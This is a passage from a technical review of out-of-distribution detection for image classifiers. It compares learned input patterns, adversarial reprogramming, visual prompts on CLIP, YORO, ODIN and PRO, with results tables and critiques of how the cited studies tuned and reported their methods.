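The pattern also works less well when only part of it is applied. In the masking experiment with the CIFAR-10 energy pattern, every partial version had a higher FPR95 than the full pattern.

Used alone, the entries above 1 in magnitude raise AUROC from 90.56% to 93.00%, about half of the full pattern's improvement, but their FPR95 is no better than without a pattern. They seem to improve the ranking of most images but not of the lowest-scoring ID images, which determine FPR95. The entries below 1 alone lower AUROC to 87.54% and also worsen FPR95.

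This could cause trouble in deployment, because some systems accept only ordinary image files, whose pixels have a limited range. Adding the pattern before converting the image to such a file would cap the pattern's largest values. Masking entries above 10 removed most of the benefit, but capping is less drastic than masking, and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

### The cost to classification

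Adding the pattern makes the classifier less accurate on the images it was trained to recognise.

| Pattern added | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 75.96% |
| Softmax pattern | 91.85% | 72.03% |
| Energy pattern | 93.49% | 74.08% |

On CIFAR-10, the softmax pattern lowers accuracy by about three percentage points, which increases the number of errors by 58%, from 516 to 815 in 10,000 images. The energy pattern increases errors by 26%. Wang and colleagues recommend the energy version as the default because it detects better and loses less accuracy. They give no accuracy figures for ImageNet.

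The obvious remedy is to run the classifier twice, taking the label from the clean image x and the score from the patterned image x + w. This keeps the original classifier's labels but requires a second forward pass. A system can reduce the computation slightly by scoring first and classifying only the images it accepts. Suppose 90% of incoming images are ID, and the CIFAR-10 energy detector accepts 95% of these and 23.7% of the others. Then 87.9% of the images need the second pass, for an average of 1.88 passes per image. An ordinary softmax or energy detector needs only one pass, since the label and the score come from the same logits.

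Even when the classifier runs twice, the accuracy of the whole system still depends on which ID images the detector rejects. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, the clean classifier's accuracy on the accepted images could be anywhere from 94.6%, if the detector rejected only correctly classified images, to 99.8%, if it rejected only errors. This range is wider than the accuracy loss that the second pass is meant to avoid, so the accuracy on accepted images would be well worth measuring, but the published results don't include it.

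### Variation between runs

Wang and colleagues repeated the main experiments with five random seeds. The table gives mean FPR95 in percent. The number after ± is the average of the standard deviations on the five OOD sets.

| Training set and score | No pattern | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 55.1 ± 1.0 | 43.1 ± 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 37.9 ± 0.8 | 24.8 ± 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 83.0 ± 0.8 | 80.3 ± 1.4 |
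| CIFAR-100, energy | 81.3 ± 0.9 | 74.6 ± 1.3 |
| ImageNet, softmax | 55.3 ± 2.4 | 40.1 ± 2.0 |
| ImageNet, energy | 52.1 ± 2.4 | 43.8 ± 1.9 |

Three figures differ from the printed ones. The 80.3 replaces the misprinted 88.27. The spreads of 1.0 and 1.6 for the CIFAR-10 softmax score replace 0.10 and 0.16. The printed spreads are about a tenth of those calculated from the individual results, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point.

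The standard deviation of an average over five OOD sets is usually smaller than the average of the five standard deviations, and never larger. For the CIFAR-10 energy detector, the average of the five is 1.9. If the errors on the sets were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.9. The true value is probably between 0.9 and 1.9, because all five results in a run share one pattern. Even at 1.9, the gain of 13 points is much too large to be due to chance. The gain of 2.8 points for the CIFAR-100 softmax detector is probably real too, since each mean comes from five runs.

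These runs may not cover every source of variation. Without a pattern, the CIFAR results vary across runs by about one point on each OOD set. If each set is a random draw of 2,000 images, as the rounding of the main results suggests, the draw alone would produce about that much spread. The five runs may therefore have used a single trained classifier. In that case, they don't show how retraining the classifier affects the gain, and the similar shapes of the five patterns aren't evidence that a pattern can transfer between networks.

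### How the settings were chosen

The softmax version has three settings to tune: the noise level σ₁, the SAM radius ρ and the weight β of the noise term. The energy version adds the constants T₁ and T₂. Wang and colleagues picked one setting at random, tried all 10 or 11 candidate values while holding the other settings fixed, kept the best value, and repeated this 50 times. Without reuse of earlier results, this could require training more than 500 patterns for one detector, which would take far more computation than training the classifier.

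They judged each candidate on held-out images from the five test collections. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Separate images stop a detector from memorising individual pictures, but it can still fit features that distinguish a whole collection, such as its typical blur or colours. The paper instead holds out entire OOD datasets and tests on one that was not used for fitting.

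A pattern can benefit less from this than some other detectors can. OOD images influence only three to five settings and never enter the training loss. The multi-layer Mahalanobis score uses a separate set of layer weights fitted for each OOD dataset. If Wang and colleagues used that version as their baseline, its strong result on CIFAR-100 benefited more directly from OOD images than the pattern's result did.

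Choosing the best of so many noisy results also makes the chosen setting look better than it is. At the chosen settings, the CIFAR-10 softmax detector had an average FPR95 of about 39% in the sweeps, but 43% in the five repeated runs. On CIFAR-100, the softmax figures were about 76% and 80%. If eleven settings were equally good and each result had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the best result would beat the true average by about 2.5 points through luck alone, which could account for much of the difference. The energy detectors show no such gap. The main results come from separate runs, so this luck should not affect them much.

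Researchers still normally tune detectors on OOD samples. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) selects settings by AUROC on the OpenOOD benchmark's validation data, which include OOD images. For ImageNet, it tries 80 combinations of settings for its own method but three values for ReAct. An uneven search like this can favour a new method even if every detector uses the same validation images.

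The choice of settings can change a qualitative conclusion. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested the Mahalanobis score on skin images with ink marks. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink with features from most layers of the network, but not all. The paper averages over 25 random seeds, but it selects the best settings separately for each kind of mark, which an operator could do only with examples of that mark.

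### Retuning on a different dataset

Wang and colleagues checked their tuning by repeating it for the softmax score with tiny-ImageNet, which is not one of the five test collections. The table shows how many percentage points the pattern changed FPR95 by, with negative numbers indicating improvements.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, tuned on test collections | CIFAR-10, tuned on tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100, tuned on test collections | CIFAR-100, tuned on tiny-ImageNet |
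|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | −11.95 | −25.25 | −5.50 | −0.95 |
| Places365 | −1.75 | +5.75 | +1.05 | −2.15 |
| Textures | −17.30 | −22.55 | −4.70 | −15.25 |
| SVHN | −21.85 | −9.55 | −2.10 | −2.15 |
| LSUN | −11.35 | −21.80 | −3.70 | +2.30 |
| Average | −12.84 | −14.68 | −2.99 | −3.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the pattern tuned on tiny-ImageNet lowers average FPR95 from 54.43% to 39.75%, a slightly larger reduction than the original pattern achieved. This is good evidence that the softmax detector's average improvement does not depend on tuning with the test collections.

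The results on individual datasets are less reassuring. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 on Places365 rises from 60.10% to 65.85%, and the gain on SVHN falls by more than half. On CIFAR-100, nearly all of the improvement comes from Textures, and the average gain on the other four datasets is only 0.7 points.

The large change in the CIFAR-10 results is surprising, because Wang and colleagues describe the two sets of best settings as very similar. In the tiny-ImageNet sweeps, the best values were σ₁ = 0.4, ρ = 0.5 and β = 3.0, compared with 0.4, 1.0 and 3.5 originally. Yet FPR95 on iSUN with the pattern fell from 43.60% to 29.75%, a difference about nine times the standard deviation between seeds. Something else may have changed between the experiments, such as the trained network.

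The tiny-ImageNet sweeps contain an error. Six of the eleven FPR95 values in the CIFAR-10 sweep over β are identical to those in the same positions of the sweep over ρ. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one of the two sweeps is unreliable.

### Tuning without OOD samples

An operator with no examples of the unfamiliar images they will meet could follow the same approach and tune on a public dataset. For the softmax pattern on small photographs, this would probably improve detection on average, but it could make some kinds of image harder to detect, and the operator would not know which. Mondal and colleagues found a similar problem with other post-hoc detectors, whose FPR95 varied enough with the OOD set used for tuning to change which detector ranked best.

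The softmax version may not need much tuning. On CIFAR-10, with the other settings at their best values, every non-zero β, every noise level and every SAM radius up to 2 gave a better average FPR95 than no pattern. On CIFAR-100, the only exceptions among the non-zero values were β = 4.5 and ρ = 5. Moderate values chosen in advance would therefore have worked reasonably well on both datasets.

The energy version is riskier. On CIFAR-10, a poorly chosen β made its FPR95 up to 13 points worse than with no pattern. Wang and colleagues recommend this version as the default, and it has the best results, but it also needs tuning the most. They published the tiny-ImageNet check only for the softmax version, so the energy version's performance after tuning on an unrelated dataset is unknown.

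Artificial OOD images are another option, but they have their own settings. Mondal and colleagues found that results depended considerably on the strength of the Gaussian noise. They also tried ID images with small adversarial perturbations, which are changes computed to increase the classifier's loss, and someone must choose the size of these too. A perturbed image of a dog still shows a dog, so a pattern tuned to reject such images might reject the wrong thing.

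Held-out classes seem more promising for choosing a pattern's settings than for training the pattern, because only the settings, which are a few numbers, would have to transfer to the original network. The operator would learn patterns with different settings for the networks retrained without some classes, then use the best settings to train a new pattern for the original network.

Mondal and colleagues describe a trade-off in how many classes to leave out. Leaving out too few means the tuning covers little of the possible unfamiliar input, while leaving out too many makes the networks unlike the one in use. They choose the number by repeating the evaluation on freshly drawn samples. For patterns, the main obstacle would be the amount of computation. Five networks and eleven values of a single setting already require 55 patterns, and on CIFAR each pattern takes nearly as much computation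 as training a classifier.

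## Reprogramming and visual prompts on other frozen models

Steering a frozen network with one reusable pattern began as an attack. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six networks trained on ImageNet count squares, read handwritten digits and classify CIFAR-10 images without changing any weights. They worried that attackers could steal computing power this way. For example, a spammer might use a photo service's classifier to solve the image CAPTCHAs that guard against fake accounts.

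The attack on the counting task worked like this.

1. Place a small image x, here 36 × 36 pixels, in the centre of an empty canvas of 299 × 299 pixels, the network's input size.
2. Fill the rest of the canvas with a trainable frame P = tanh(W ⊙ M). The mask M is 0 in the centre and 1 elsewhere, and the tanh function keeps every entry between −1 and 1, the range of ordinary pixels in these networks.
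3. Assign each new label to an old class. The first ten ImageNet classes stood for one to ten squares, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.
4. Adjust W by gradient descent until the network gives the assigned class a high probability.

The same frame then goes around every image. The table gives the range of accuracies over the six architectures.

| New task | Networks | Accuracy (%) |
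|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | Trained on ImageNet | 97.6–99.99 |
| Handwritten digits | Trained on ImageNet | 95.0–97.5 |
| Handwritten digits, pixels shuffled | Trained on ImageNet | 96.8–97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet | 58.6–69.1 |
| Handwritten digits | Random weights | 10.3–93.3 |

Later researchers used the technique for transfer learning, adapting a trained model to a new task. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021) describes a version that needs only the model's outputs, not its weights or gradients. This version repurposed ImageNet classifiers for medical tasks such as detecting melanoma.

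*Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) calls the pattern a visual prompt, by analogy with the prompts that steer language models. It focuses mainly on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "This is a photo of a dog" and choosing the most similar one. It can classify images into new classes without further training, which is called zero-shot classification.

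The table compares the prompt with two standard ways of adapting a model, by average accuracy (in percent) over 12 datasets. A linear probe trains a new linear classifier on the frozen model's features, and full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

| Model | Zero-shot | Visual prompt | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.2 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| ResNeXt (Instagram photos) | – | 32.4 | 71.7 | 83.2 |
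| BiT-M (ImageNet-21k) | – | 32.6 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | – | 25.7 | 72.5 | 84.3 |

The prompt works fairly well on CLIP and badly on the ordinary classifiers, probably in part because new labels are assigned arbitrarily to the old classes. In a small test with cats and dogs, a ResNet-50 reached 100% accuracy when "dog" corresponded to an ImageNet dog class and "cat" to a cat class, but only 62.5% when the two were swapped. CLIP avoids this problem because captions name the new classes.

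The gain on CLIP also varied a lot between datasets. Accuracy on SVHN rose from 5.1% to 88.4%, while accuracy on photographs of food and pets fell by about a percentage point. Bahng and colleagues found larger gains on datasets unlike ImageNet and on datasets whose images resemble one another, and suggest that a single pattern may not suit a very diverse dataset.

### Why a frozen network responds

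Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey, describe all these methods with one formula:

new output = O(f(I(x)))

Here f is the frozen model, I changes the input, and O converts the old outputs into answers for the new task. The detector of Wang and colleagues fits this scheme, where I(x) = x + w and O computes the score and compares it with a threshold.

One explanation in the survey is that small input changes can add up over many layers and produce a large change in the output. This sensitivity makes adversarial examples possible and may also allow a pattern to redirect the network. But sensitivity to tiny changes can't be essential, because Elsayed and colleagues also reprogrammed a network trained to resist adversarial examples, with 97.52% accuracy on digits against 97.53% for the ordinary version. They point out that such training covers small perturbations,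 whereas a reprogramming pattern can be large.

The survey's other main explanation is that the pattern moves new images into a region of the network's internal features where its existing computations are useful. This should require some similarity between the old and new data, at least in how the network represents them. The shuffled-digit results are hard to explain this way, since the digits look nothing like photographs and the networks still classified them with about 97% accuracy. Digits are an easy task, though, and the much lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that a frame can't make a network perform every task well.

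The original training seems to matter. Five of the six networks with random weights stayed below 46% accuracy on digits, although the sixth reached 93%. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) quotes a later finding that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks. Elsayed and colleagues caution that random networks may do badly for a simple reason, such as poorly scaled weights. Ye and colleagues say a complete theory is still an open problem.

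OOD detection should be one of the easier cases for reprogramming, because the classifier was already trained on ID images. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute their method's success partly to the close relation between classification and detection.

### Frames and overlays

A frame doesn't change any pixels of the inserted picture, but the picture has to fit inside it. Digits 28 pixels wide fit easily on a 299-pixel canvas. A photograph that already fills the input has to be shrunk, which permanently removes detail.

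An overlay, such as the pattern w, keeps the picture at full size and changes its pixel values. Subtracting w would restore the picture exactly, but the network doesn't do this, and a large entry in w can keep a rectified linear unit at zero whatever the picture shows at that point.

In *Model Reprogramming Outperforms Fine-tuning on Out-of-distribution Data in Text-Image Encoders*, Geng and Chen (2024) reduced ImageNet photographs to different sizes before giving them to zero-shot CLIP. The results give an idea of how much lost detail hurts performance. At 64 pixels a side instead of 224, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 50.6%, and average FPR95 on four OOD sets rose from 62.2% to 71.7%.

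Bahng and colleagues combined the two designs. They enlarged every picture to the full 224 × 224 pixels and added the pattern only in a border 30 pixels wide, which had 69,840 trainable numbers. On satellite images, the border did better than the square patches they tried, and accuracy began to fall when patterns had more than about 70,000 numbers. They think the border works because the object is usually in the centre. This explanation is consistent with the shape of the pattern that Wang and colleagues learned.

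*You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from earlier work in which overlays do better than frames on average. With a ResNet-18 and a learned linear mapping from old outputs to new labels, overlays averaged 60.8% accuracy over 12 datasets and frames averaged 56.3%. Overlays led 89.5% to 63.1% on traffic signs, but frames led 46.7% to 39.9% on CIFAR-100. The pictures inside the frames were also smaller, so the type of pattern is not the only difference.

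A frame around the image is a poor fit for a CIFAR classifier, because the input is only 32 pixels wide and making room for the frame would mean shrinking pictures that are already tiny.

### OOD detection with reprogrammed CLIP

Geng and Chen tested whether reprogramming preserves CLIP's ability to detect unfamiliar images better than fine-tuning does. They kept both encoders frozen and trained changes to the image and caption inputs at the same time. For images, they trained a border of pixels, using the same tanh formula as the original attack. For captions, they trained a table that replaces each word fragment with a vector, plus one vector that is added to all of them.

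Training raised the similarity between ID images and the captions for their classes. It used no OOD images or noise. OOD detection used the softmax score, computed from an image's similarities to the captions. For CIFAR-10, the OOD sets were iSUN, LSUN, Places365 and Textures. For ImageNet, they were iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN (scenes), Places and Textures.

A second version, the residual reprogrammer, mixes the features of the patterned image with those of the original:

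F(x) = 0.6 f(patterned x) + 0.4 f(x)

It treats the captions in the same way. The table gives results for the smaller of two CLIP models, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 / AUROC | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 89.2 | 24.95 / 95.10 | 59.4 | 63.67 / 80.69 |
| Linear probe | 94.9 | 32.36 / 94.99 | 72.4 | 69.12 / 79.17 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.2 | 42.89 / 93.40 | 73.1 | 77.62 / 76.18 |
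| Reprogramming | 95.2 | 25.70 / 95.62 | 72.0 | 70.06 / 77.89 |
| Residual reprogramming | 95.6 | 21.75 / 96.51 | 72.6 | 65.36 / 79.79 |

Full fine-tuning harms OOD detection on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and reprogramming harms it much less. On CIFAR-10, plain reprogramming is six points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP and detects OOD images about as well. On ImageNet, plain reprogramming is no better than a linear probe, and every adapted model detects OOD images less well than unadapted CLIP.

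The same split between datasets is sharper for the larger CLIP model. Plain reprogramming lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from the zero-shot model's 16.81% to 14.68%, but raised it on ImageNet from 36.63% to 52.36%, almost the same as the linear probe's 52.50%. Geng and Chen write that no adapted version of the larger model beat zero-shot detection, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this.

The pixels' contribution is hard to determine because the caption table was trained with them. CoOp, which learns only the captions, had an FPR95 of 42.10% on CIFAR-10, which is some indirect evidence that captions alone would not have been enough. But CoOp learns captions differently, and a single OOD set, Places365, accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap between CoOp and plain reprogramming.

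The residual version's advantage comes from partly undoing the pattern. On CIFAR-10, mixing the patterned and original features gives better detection than using either alone, so the two seem to make different mistakes. A similar mixture would be easy to try with Wang and colleagues' detector. An operator who already runs the classifier twice to keep the labels accurate could combine the scores s(x) and s(x + w) with almost no extra computation.

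None of this shows how well a pattern trained for detection would work on CLIP. Geng and Chen's loss only rewards correct classification of ID images, so it corresponds to training with β = 0. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, that setting helped a little on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. The CLIP results are similarly mixed.

A noise term would be simple to add. Training could fill the gap in the frame with Gaussian noise and require the resulting image to be equally similar to every caption. It is less clear whether this would help on photographs, since CLIP's training data, 400 million captioned images from the web, covers far more ordinary scenes and textures than a CIFAR classifier's.

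CLIP's pretraining may already help detection more than a learned pattern does. Both papers tested CIFAR-10 detectors on iSUN, Places365 and Textures. Over these three sets, FPR95 averages 25.1% for zero-shot CLIP with the plain softmax score and 28.4% for the energy detector with a learned pattern on WRN-40-2. CLIP's lead comes from Places365 (15.9% against 36.3%), and it is clearly worse on iSUN. It also classifies CIFAR-10 less accurately, and its image encoder is a much larger network.

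### How much training a pattern needs

Much of the benefit credited to trained patterns may come from poor use of the frozen model's outputs. Li, Ansari and colleagues left the pattern at its starting values and replaced only the mapping from old outputs to new labels. Their method, YORO, passes each training image through the model once and records all its outputs z, which for an ImageNet classifier are 1,000 logits. It then computes the mean output μ_c of each new class c and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. A new image goes to the class with the largest value of

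g_c(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

where π_c is the share of training images in class c. This is linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, with a correction that stabilises the covariance estimate. A second version, YORO-FP, then trains the pattern for 20 passes. The table gives accuracy in percent for overlays on a ResNet-18.

| Method | Average of 12 datasets | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | SVHN |
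|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and linear mapping, 200 passes | 60.8 | 39.9 | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| YORO, no pattern training | 69.1 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 60.6 |
| YORO-FP, 20 passes | 71.9 | 64.8 | 84.5 | 84.7 |

On average, an untrained pattern with a better mapping outperforms a pattern trained for 200 passes. The untrained pattern also did better on validation images in 78.6% of the ResNet-18 overlay runs. On CLIP with 16 training images per class, training the pattern did not improve the average (77.0% with training and 77.2% without).

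Pattern training still matters for images far from the model's original data. It raised accuracy on SVHN by 24 points, and on traffic signs, long training with a simple mapping remained the best of the three. This agrees with Bahng and colleagues' earlier finding that patterns help most on unfamiliar kinds of data.

The results suggest a check for OOD detection as well. Before training a pattern, one could see how much a better use of the unmodified classifier's outputs achieves. A good mapping for classification is not automatically a good detector, though. YORO assumes that each class's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the same assumption that underlies the Mahalanobis score. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the density of z in class c, weighted by π_c, is

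−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + g_c(z)

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect classification, but it matters for detection because it helps show how far z lies from all the classes.

For a single output z with variance 1 and two equally common classes with means −1 and 1, the model gives the second class a probability of 88% at z = 1, exactly on that class's mean. At z = 10, nine standard deviations from the nearest mean, the probability is above 99.9999%. The second input would therefore get a higher softmax score than the first, but its Mahalanobis score would lead to rejection. Both scores can be computed from the means and covariance from YORO's single pass, so comparing them with and without a learned pattern would take little computation. Li, Ansari and colleagues focus on classification accuracy.

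## Perturbations computed separately for each image

A learned pattern adds the same numbers to every image. The main alternative is to compute a very small change for each test image, usually from the gradient of the score with respect to that image's pixels. ODIN and PRO both do this, but ODIN changes the image to raise its score and PRO to lower it.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to the softmax score. The first divides every logit by a temperature T:

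S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

With T = 1, this is the ordinary score. At T = 1,000, the class probabilities are almost equal for every image, but the tiny differences still rank the images. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others.

| Logits | Softmax score, T = 1 | Average gap | Softmax score, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
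| (6, 5, −5) | 0.731 | 6 | 0.33467 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 3 | 0.33400 |

The first row has the lower score at T = 1 because its second logit is only slightly below its first. At T = 1,000 it has the higher score. Liang and colleagues found that ID images more often have logits like those in the first row. A picture of a dog, for instance, gets a fairly high logit for "cat" and a very low one for "truck", whereas the lower logits of an OOD image tend to be close together.

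The second change is the input step:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

It moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the detector then scores x̃ instead of x. If ε is small,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where the last factor is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose two images have the same score, but this sum is 100 for the ID image and 40 for the OOD image. With ε = 0.001, the log scores rise by 0.10 and 0.04, so a threshold can now separate the two images.

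ODIN therefore assumes that ID images have larger gradients. Liang and colleagues checked this on a CIFAR-10 network and found that it held for most of their OOD sets, even among images with equal scores.

In the 2017 results, FPR95 on iSUN fell from 37.2% to 6.3% with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and from 40.6% to 21.3% with a wide residual network. The improvement was much smaller when the OOD images resembled the training images. When the DenseNet was trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and the other 20 served as OOD data, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

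The tuning favored the method, though, because Liang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images from each OOD set to choose the best of ten temperatures and 21 step sizes. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this produces a separate step size for every OOD set, and proposes a search that uses no OOD data.

### PRO

Chen and colleagues start from the opposite idea, that a small change can lower the scores of OOD images more easily than those of ID images. Their method, Perturbation Rectified OOD detection (PRO), looks for the lowest score near each image. Given a score g, a step length ε and a number of steps n, it works as follows.

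1. Compute g(x) on the original image and record it.
2. Compute the gradient of g at the current image and replace x by x − ε sign(∇ₓ g(x)).
3. Compute and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until n steps are complete.
5. Return the lowest recorded score.

Taking the minimum score matters because a step can overshoot. Suppose an ID image gets scores of 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.94, and an OOD image gets 0.98, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.78. The OOD image starts with the higher score, but PRO returns 0.94 for the ID image and 0.70 for the OOD image. Chen and colleagues found that large steps often raised OOD scores even though the steps followed the gradient downwards.

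The perturbations computed for each image are very small. One of the listed settings for CIFAR-10 uses five steps of 0.001 on normalised pixels, so no value moves by more than 0.005, about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. By contrast, some entries of the learned pattern exceed 10.

PRO works with any differentiable score. Besides the softmax score, Chen and colleagues apply it to generalised entropy (GEN), which sums p^γ(1 − p)^γ over the M largest class probabilities p. This sum is small when the classifier is confident, so the score is its negative.

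### The link to adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier on images altered to make its loss as large as possible. Chen and colleagues argue that it should help PRO, because it limits how far a perturbation can lower ID scores. Suppose that, averaged over ID images, the worst-case loss within the permitted perturbations is below some number B:

E[max over δ of −log p_y(x + δ)] < B

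The largest class probability p_max is never below the true class's probability p_y, so

E[min over δ of log p_max(x + δ)] > −B

Jensen's inequality, which for the exponential function says that the average of exp(u) is at least exp of the average of u, then gives

E[min over δ of p_max(x + δ)] > exp(−B)

With B = 0.1, the average softmax score of ID images stays above 0.90 under the worst perturbation. This guaranteed minimum drops to 0.37 with B = 1 and to 0.10 with B = 2.3, a level that any ten-class classifier already meets.

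The proof does not cover OOD images. Chen and colleagues expect the scores of these images to fall further because the network was not trained to be stable on them, but a network can be stable without such training. For example, if an image is scaled up far enough, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, its logit gap becomes too large for a small perturbation to close, and its softmax score would stay near 1 throughout PRO's search.

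The bound also covers only the average score. If 95% of ID images kept a score of 1 and the rest fell to 0.1, the average would still be 0.955, but the threshold would have to drop to 0.1 to accept more than 95% of ID images.

Chen and colleagues measured and plotted how far one gradient step shifted the scores, and found larger shifts for out-of-distribution images on networks with and without robust training.

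### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested one standard network design and four classifiers from RobustBench, a collection of networks trained to withstand corrupted or attacked images. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over CIFAR-100, tiny-ImageNet, handwritten digits, SVHN, Textures and Places365. They used the OpenOOD protocol, so these values are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

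| Classifier | Softmax | ODIN | PRO, softmax | GEN | PRO, GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default ResNet-18 | 37.21 | 63.81 | 31.38 | 41.04 | 29.60 |
| LRR | 32.85 | 68.73 | 26.36 | 42.85 | 19.82 |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 21.41 | 22.80 | 23.09 | 21.42 | 23.91 |
| Binary-CARD-Deck | 25.15 | 24.77 | 29.12 | 25.15 | 27.21 |
| AugMix-ResNeXt | 25.19 | 40.67 | 25.13 | 24.23 | 23.92 |

On the default network, PRO improves GEN by 11 points, but KNN is still slightly better at 27.52%. On LRR, it improves GEN by 23 points, and PRO with GEN is clearly the best detector.

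The main paper presents LRR as evidence that robust training and PRO work well together. The FPR95 results for the other three robust networks, which appear only in the supplement, do not support this. PRO worsens FPR95 on both CARD-Decks, which are ensembles, and barely changes it on AugMix-ResNeXt. The AUROC results are slightly more favorable to PRO, but with GEN the gain is less than half a point on each of the three.

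LRR is also an odd choice for testing the theorem. Chen and colleagues call it adversarially robust, but they chose it for its accuracy under common corruptions such as noise and blur. They report nothing to show that its worst-case loss is low, so the bound may be useless for this network.

On the default network, PRO helps most on near-OOD images, where the learned pattern helped least. It lowers the softmax score's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 53.08% to 38.22%, but raises it on handwritten digits from 23.64% to 28.73%. The near-OOD gain is much smaller in AUROC, which rises from 87.19% to 88.18%. If FPR95 here treats OOD images as the positive class, that could explain the difference, because FPR95 would then depend mainly on the most confident OOD images, whose scores PRO is designed to lower.

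### Why ODIN does worse than the softmax score

On the default CIFAR-10 network, ODIN's FPR95 is on average 27 points worse than that of the softmax score, which ODIN was meant to improve on. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still lists ODIN among the methods that improve on the softmax score.

Chen and colleagues explain that the input step makes the classifier falsely confident on near-OOD images, while its confidence on ID images is already so high that it rises little. This is probably part of the reason, but the damage is even greater on SVHN, a far-OOD set, where FPR95 rises from 25.82% to 68.61%. ID scores are also far from any ceiling at ODIN's usual temperature of 1,000, where every score is close to 0.1.

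Some of the loss seems to come from the temperature. A high temperature makes the score depend on the size of the logit gaps, and other logit-based scores also do badly on this network. The energy score, for example, has an FPR95 of 48.24% without perturbing the input.

Most of the remaining loss probably comes from the direction of the step. One version of PRO takes steps that lower the temperature-scaled softmax score, and T is 1,000 in the example settings for CIFAR-10. This version's FPR95 is 31.86%, half of ODIN's.

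To first order, the assumptions behind ODIN and PRO can't both hold for the same score on the same images. A small step changes the log score by ε‖∇ₓ log S‖₁, upward in ODIN and downward in PRO. If ID images have larger gradients, their log scores rise more under ODIN but also fall more under PRO. PRO's success on this network suggests that ODIN's assumption fails there, although PRO takes several steps and the approximation gets worse with each one.

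*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) found large, erratic gradients for SVHN images in the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. These are gradients with respect to features rather than pixels, so they are only indirect evidence against ODIN's assumption.

The original tuning would have hidden such a failure because it chose settings separately for each OOD set, using held-out images from that set. The candidates included T = 1 and ε = 0, which together give the ordinary softmax score. Tuning could therefore turn off the input perturbation for any set where it did harm on the held-out images. OpenOOD instead tunes each detector on one validation set and applies the same settings to all the test sets.

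ODIN still beats the softmax score in some later tests. In *Learning ODIN*, Jevnisek and Avidan (2022) report an average FPR95 of 35.31% for ODIN and 56.81% for the softmax score, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. But the energy score reaches 35.26% in the same test, so ODIN's gain may come from using the logits rather than from changing the image. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise says that temperature scaling generally helps more than perturbing the input. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the learned pattern improved ODIN, ODIN alone did better than the softmax score but worse than MaxLogit.

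Jevnisek and Avidan try to train the classifier to satisfy ODIN's assumption. They add a penalty equal to the size of the true class's probability gradient divided by the summed sizes of the other classes' gradients. Minimising this quotient should shrink the true class's gradient relative to the others, which seems to be the reverse of what they want. The quotient also can't exceed 1, because the class probabilities sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero, and its weight in the loss is only one millionth. Such a small term seems unlikely to explain the reported gains, such as a fall in ODIN's FPR95 from 35.33% to 27.63% on a ResNet-34.

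### More classes and larger images

PRO's advantage mostly disappears on larger problems. On CIFAR-100 with the default network, PRO changes GEN's FPR95 by less than a percentage point for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The table shows FPR95 / AUROC, in percent, for the default ImageNet network.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 65.68 / 76.02 | 51.45 / 85.23 |
| ODIN | 72.50 / 74.75 | 43.96 / 89.47 |
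| PRO, softmax | 65.00 / 76.90 | 52.87 / 85.54 |
| GEN | 65.32 / 76.85 | 35.61 / 89.76 |
| PRO, GEN | 65.13 / 76.62 | 37.21 / 89.32 |

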